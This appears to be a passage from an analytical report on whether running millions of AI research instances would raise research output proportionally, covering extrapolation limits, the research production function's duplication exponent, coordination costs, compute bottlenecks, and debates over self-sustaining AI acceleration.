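King and Zeng quote Mark Twain's joke about the Mississippi to show the danger of trusting an assumed pattern. The river had been getting shorter by 1.3 miles a year, so Twain calculated that the lower river must have been over 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier and would be less than two miles long in another 742 years.

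King and Zeng concede that their tests may be too cautious when researchers know the form of the relationship and are sure it holds for the new case. Nobody knows this about research by millions of AI instances, so their stricter standard is better here.

The critics are still right that small data sets fail more often. In the earlier exchange over the peacekeeping study, King and Zeng used an experiment by the political scientist Michael Hiscox to show that small data sets can pass. With 942 observations, 98.7% of the imagined cases were inside the hull, but the share fell to 78.7% with a random sample of 122 observations and to 50% with 22.

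The problem is extreme with only two past programmes. If the variables are workforce and share of GDP, the hull is a straight line from the Manhattan Project, at 125,000 people and 0.4%, to NASA, at 411,000 and 0.8%. A programme with 268,000 people and 0.6% of GDP lies exactly on the line. One with the same workforce and 0.5% of GDP is outside the hull, although both of its values fall between those of the two past programmes. An analyst can make almost any projection fail by adding variables, so failing a test against two cases is weak evidence that a projection is unusual. King and Zeng require researchers to choose the variables before running the tests, which at least prevents them from adding one to get the result they want.

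### What it means to fail

A claim that fails these tests may still be true, but the historical data cannot show whether it is, because models that fit the past equally well may make very different predictions. A sceptic who concludes from the Manhattan Project and Apollo that 5 million instances would mostly get in each other's way is extrapolating just as far as someone who expects them to be as productive as past workers.

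A well-supported theory can justify a conclusion far outside the data. In a comment on King and Zeng's work, the political scientist James Morrow recalled a college friend who wondered how the world would look if light travelled at 30 miles an hour instead of about 670 million. No observation came close to that speed, but the friend could reason from relativity. King and Zeng agreed that theory can help where data are missing, but added that even good theories need testing. In 1999 the physicist Lene Hau slowed light to 38 miles an hour in a laboratory. The surge argument has no comparably well-supported theory, and economists' formulas for research output are based on much smaller workforces.

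King and Zeng give researchers five options when a question lies too far from the data:

- accept the uncertainty and report it;
- collect cases closer to the one in question;
- find a theory that favours one of the competing models;
- work out what else the theory implies and test a prediction closer to the case in question;
- ask a different question that the available data can answer.

An AI developer can collect cases closer to the projection more easily than a historian can, because it can create them. It could repeatedly double its number of instances, while holding reviewers and computing power per instance constant, and use each result to predict the next. Eight doublings of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would produce more than 5 million. If one doubling added much less output than predicted, the developer could correct its forecasting model before paying for the next.

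## How research output changes as the number of researchers grows

No past research programme was close in size to 5 million AI instances, so a forecast of their output has to come from a formula. Economists have a standard formula for research, but its predictions for a workforce this large vary more than sixfold depending on one exponent, whose value past data do not establish.

### The research production function

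Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and changed the equation for research to fit the evidence. Economists now usually write it as

new knowledge per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

The symbols have the following meanings.

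- L is research labour, the number of people or instances doing research.
- A is the existing stock of knowledge, or the level a technology has reached.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. It shows how much the pace of discovery rises when more researchers work at the same time.
- φ (phi) shows how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if they use up the easy ones.

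*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

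Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The table shows how much effective effort rises when labour grows from the space programme's 411,000 people to 5 million instances, and when Anthropic's 30,000 agents double eight times.

| λ | From 411,000 to 5 million | After eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times | 256 times |
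| 0.75 | 6.5 times | 64 times |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.25 | 1.9 times | 4 times |

With λ at 0.25, 5 million workers achieve less than twice as much as 411,000 would, and each contributes on average about 15% as much as a worker in the smaller group. The exponent λ accounts for usable work that duplicates other work. An analyst who has already lowered the usable share of AI work to allow for duplication would count it twice by also applying λ.

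### Why λ may be below 1

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call duplicated research the "stepping on toes" effect. They say it can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or intentional, as when several companies race to patent a faster computer chip and only the winner profits.

A developer that directs all its AI instances can avoid such races between them and keep a list of what each is working on. But accidental duplication may be worse than among human researchers, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

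Accidental duplication can grow quickly as agents are added. Suppose a research goal has 1,000 promising approaches, and each agent picks one at random without knowing the others' picks. A hundred agents will try about 95 different approaches, because few of them choose the same one. A thousand agents will try about 632, and 10,000 will try practically all 1,000. The first tenfold increase in agents multiplies the number of approaches tried by 6.6, which corresponds to λ = 0.82. The next multiplies it by only 1.6, or λ = 0.2.

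If a coordinator gave each agent a different approach, λ would stay at 1 up to the thousandth agent. After that, extra agents could only repeat earlier work until somebody thought of new approaches. In both cases λ changes with the size of the workforce, so a value measured with a few hundred agents may be far too high for a million.

Published estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a twelvefold rise in labour increases effective effort by only about 65%. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning journals may have favoured certain results.

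The estimates behind the 0.2 average vary in ways that matter for AI. They tend to be higher in studies that measure labour directly, and lower in studies that use a country's population instead or include only rich countries. They are also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in research effort that are unrelated to how well the research is going. The studies cover people, mostly spread across many competing organisations, so the average is a reason to doubt a value near 1 but not a measurement for AI instances.

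### What falling research productivity can show

*Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on research effort. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. In the industries, products and companies it examined, the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply.

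"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives Moore's Law as its clearest case. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research effort grew by about 7% a year over the roughly four decades of data.

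It is tempting to read this as proof that large research workforces get in their own way, but it could also mean that the remaining improvements are harder to find. In the formula, λ represents the first explanation and φ the second. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the data give only one number for the two of them:

λ ÷ (1 − φ) = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of research labour

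For chips, doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, and dividing that by 7% gives a ratio of 5. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0.8 produces that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.9. With the lower λ, researchers duplicate each other's work more but benefit more from earlier knowledge.

Both pairs fit the history of chips equally well, but their predictions for a sudden surge differ. If the workforce rose twelvefold overnight, the first pair would predict twelve times the pace of progress and the second only 3.5 times. Their predictions of how far the larger workforce had advanced the technology would eventually converge, because its progress would slow more gradually under the second pair. But the surge argument is about the first few years, when the predictions differ most. King and Zeng describe this kind of model dependence, and data from more years of steady growth would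 not remove it.

It is also hard to separate cause from effect. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reviewed the methods for estimating such formulas and tried them on several kinds of software. Their best data were on the chess program Stockfish, for which they estimated the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ) at 0.825. The link between effort and progress was statistically significant, but they still called the evidence weak because they could not correct for the effect of progress on effort. For example, volunteers may do more work on a chess program when it is improving quickly. They also warned that dividing one growth rate by another probably overstates the returns to chess research considerably.

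Erdil and his co-authors found very weak statistical evidence that their measure of research effort had any effect on the productivity of whole economies. To estimate λ separately from φ, an analyst needs changes in the workforce that are sudden, large and unrelated to how promising the research looks. Such changes have been rare in the past, but an AI developer can produce them by starting more instances.

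### Communication links and modules

Adding people can cause delays as well as duplicated work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding staff to a late software project delays it further. His reasons were that newcomers need training, some tasks have to be done in order, and everyone has more people to coordinate with.

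If each of n workers may need to talk to every other, the number of possible links is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Each of n workers can link with n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1)/2 possible links when each pair is counted once. Doubling the workforce therefore roughly quadruples the number of possible links. An organisation can avoid most of them by dividing workers into groups of ten, with one member of each group also belonging to a group at the next level up.

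| Workers | Links if everyone talks to everyone | Links in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |
| 1,000,000 | About 500 billion | About 5 million |

With groups of ten, the number of links per worker stays at about five however large the organisation becomes. This works when the project consists of modules, parts that a group can build from a fixed description of what the other parts will do. A group writing the payment system for a website needs to know what information the shopping basket sends it, but not how the basket works. The calutron operators at Oak Ridge needed to talk to one another even less.

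Research is harder to divide this way, because a discovery can change what everyone else should do. If one group finds that a popular training method fails on large models, every group using that method needs to know. In a hierarchy of a million workers, the news may have to pass through up to eleven groups, any of which may delay or distort it.

AI instances have some advantages over human researchers. A new copy needs no schooling, although it still has to learn the state of the project, and all the copies can consult a shared written record. But if each of a million instances adds one page and reads everyone else's, together they have to read about a trillion pages. A developer can eliminate most of this reading with good summaries or search tools, as long as they don't leave out a result that a group needs.

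### When computing power for experiments stays fixed

Even perfectly coordinated workers may run short of other resources, such as computing power. Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week, and each agent can prepare and analyse one experiment a week. Going from 500 agents to 1,000 doubles the number of experiments, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds none because the chips are already running at capacity.

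The extra 9,000 agents could still help by preparing each experiment more carefully. If this raised the share of experiments with a useful result from 10% to 30%, the developer would get 300 useful results a week instead of 100, so ten times the labour would have produced three times the output. However many agents were added, the total could not exceed 1,000 a week, the number of experiments run, unless the agents found a way to learn more from each experiment or to run it with less computing power.

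Economists describe such cases with a formula that combines labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E:

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 if they are interchangeable and falls as each becomes harder to replace. The table starts with one unit of each input and increases only labour.

| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
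|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 500 |
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Extremely negative | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is −1, output never doubles, however many agents the developer adds. When ρ is close to 0, the results are the same as for λ = 0.5 with no shortage of computing power. A developer that saw only these results could not tell whether its agents were duplicating each other's work or waiting for chips, so it would not know whether to improve coordination or add chips.

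Experiments already use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models (cited in Cunningham and colleagues). The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

### The dispute over self-sustaining acceleration

The value of ρ matters to a larger dispute about whether AI could speed up its own development without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It would happen if each improvement in AI sped up AI research enough that the next one came sooner, even as improvements became harder to find. Two of the paper's nine authors work at METR and wrote in a METR note (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five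 years, to accelerate.

Forethought expects AI to speed up research greatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that AI research effort will grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The gap would remain large even if much research were duplicated. If λ were only 0.2, a 25-fold increase in labour would still raise effective effort by about 90% in a year, while a 5% increase would raise it by 1%. The projection assumes that developers keep adding hardware and making models cheaper to run at the same rate.

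The same paper accepts that progress would speed up less in fields such as particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments, than in mathematics and computer science. AI research is done on computers, but large training experiments are expensive too. In other work for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that fixed computing power would not necessarily stop progress from accelerating. AI researchers could learn more from small models and choose experiments more carefully, and each gain in efficiency would let them run more experiments on the same chips.

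Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour replaces computing power in AI research, using data from leading AI companies and changes in the relative prices of the two. They found that researchers seem able to replace computing power fairly easily if experiments can stay the same size while models grow, but can hardly replace it at all if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 piece for Epoch AI that the debate needs experiments.

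There is some evidence that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a developer would eventually have to buy more chips before it could benefit from further algorithmic discoveries. But companies may have found mainly algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for other kinds.

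#### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort;
- the gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests;
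- the number of points by which that score rises as algorithms become more efficient, which they put at about 6.5 on a logarithmic scale.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. One more point on the index would then have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that an intermediate model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold at every point would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that self-sustaining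 acceleration had probably not begun, but that it may begin soon because each additional point seems to help research more than the last.

The result depends on which estimate of past progress an analyst trusts, so it is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper also cites a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, more than doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same fourfold gain would be enough. Using instead the 0.825 that *Estimating Idea Production* gives for computer chess raises the threshold to about 19%.

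The paper's data also allow a check that does not rely on what staff say about their own productivity. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the gain from a better model depends on how much of that budget goes to running AI agents. Older estimates suggest that a one-point improvement is worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more copies of the old model. Agents would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold under the highest estimate, and even the whole budget would fall just short under the lowest. No developer has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but not how large that part had become.

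#### Other reasons for a temporary surge

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency. AI agents might perfect it within days, but that would only double its speed. If training requires two processes and agents improve only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. In both cases, progress would speed up briefly and then slow.

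In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. The comparison is useful for the yield claim because it separates better agents from more agents. A thousand short robots would clear the lower branches sooner than ten, but they would never reach the higher ones. If AI research is like this, an early trial with extra instances could go very well and still be a poor guide to what they would achieve a month later.

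Recent evidence on how well AI models do research is mixed. In tests that gave people 8 to 40 hours, AI models generally did better than people at optimisation problems but solved few complicated debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If models also become better at choosing research directions, they may make discoveries that today's agents cannot.

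The dispute over self-sustaining acceleration differs somewhat from the one over the surge argument. A million AI instances could be extremely useful without causing such acceleration, which could also come from better models even if nobody ran a million copies. But a severe shortage of computing power would undermine both the surge argument and the case for self-sustaining acceleration, because extra labour would have little to work with.

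### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can now directly vary the number of AI agents working together, which they could seldom do with people. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian et al., 2025) tested networks of different sizes, the largest with more than a thousand agents, on tasks such as writing software and answering exam questions. As agents were added, quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. An exponent measured during the quick rise would have badly overstated the benefit of adding more agents.

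Kim and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams given the same computing power. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. The number of steps the agents took rose with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the steps. This is close to Brooks's formula, in which communication grows with the square of team size when everyone talks to everyone.

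These results support Brooks's point about modules and show that no single λ applies to all work done by AI agents. They are weaker evidence about research programmes. The tasks were short and had known answers, so the agents could not open up new questions for each other as researchers do. Because the second experiment had a fixed budget, larger teams also had less computing power per agent. A developer that adds hardware along with agents might see a better result.

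### What AI has done to output so far

Measurements from ordinary work avoid some of these problems because they cover real projects that last for months. They tend to show large gains in activity and much smaller gains in finished results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases, the finished versions that users receive, by only 30%.

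If both figures applied to the same projects, coding activity would have risen 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so output would have grown as roughly the 0.25th power of activity. Predicting output from activity alone would therefore be misleading. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. The exponent is not an estimate of λ, because coding activity does not measure the number of workers and some releases contain far more than others.

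Figures from AI companies follow a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Self-reports can be badly wrong, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

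Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The company, which used its own models to rate the work, reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and its November decision that it had met the threshold relied partly on forecasts.

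Amdahl's law explains why both findings can be true. If the 26% were a share of the time that research takes, and Claude reduced that time to nothing, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the index measures who leads the work, not how long it takes. But it shows that automation can rise rapidly without an equally rapid rise in output.

None of these measurements varied the number of instances while holding other conditions steady. Between February and August, Anthropic's models also improved, and its staff gained practice using them. The figures are better evidence of how useful AI was at a given time than of what the next hundred thousand instances would add.

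### Raising the number of instances tenfold at a time

A developer can directly measure how output changes with the number of AI researchers by using the same trial that tests how well research divides, in which groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instances work on randomly assigned goals. If the groups worked on the same goal in turn, the first group would make the easy discoveries, and the later, larger groups would look less productive than they were. A separate team should repeat the experiments so that the count of distinct findings is reliable.

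Suppose the three group sizes produce an average of 20, 110 and 350 such findings a month. These numbers are invented. The developer can calculate the exponent for each tenfold step by taking the base-10 logarithm of the larger group's average divided by the smaller group's.

| Step | Findings added | Instances added per extra finding | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 instances | 90 | 10 | 0.74 |
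| 1,000 to 10,000 instances | 240 | 38 | 0.50 |

The exponent falls from 0.74 to 0.50, so the developer should not assume that it will stay at 0.50 at the next step. If it did, 100,000 instances would produce about 1,100 findings. If it fell by another 0.24, they would produce about 640. The developer should record both predictions before running the larger group. A result well below 640 would mean that some limit had become more severe, and that the developer should not use the formula to predict results for a million instances.

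Each step needs two versions to show what limits output. In one, total computing power for experiments stays fixed, as it would if a developer started more instances on its existing chips. In the other, computing power rises with the number of instances. If the exponent were 0.5 in the first version and 0.9 in the second, the main limit would be computing power. If it were 0.5 in both, the developer should look for duplication, poor coordination or overloaded reviewers. It could test whether reviewers are overloaded by repeating the step with more of them.

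Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. They note that it would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. Suppose they answered 1.3, 1.4 and 2 times as fast. Multiplying the first two gives only about 1.8, so doubling both would speed up progress more than the separate gains suggest. This would be a sign that a shortage of either input limits the gain from adding the other. Managers may guess wrongly, but they could answer within a day.

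A developer that is already expanding would pass through many of these sizes anyway. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The test's additional cost would come mainly from repeating the smaller runs and checking the findings. A better model might find approaches that the old one missed, so the developer would need to repeat at least the cheaper steps with each new model.

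Before each step, the developer should set the lowest return that would justify taking it. If an additional finding is worth the monthly cost of 50 instances, both steps in the example are justified. The next step would not be, because even under the higher prediction, each additional finding would require about 120 more instances. If the second version of the test showed that computing power for experiments was the limit, the developer would then do better to spend the money on that.
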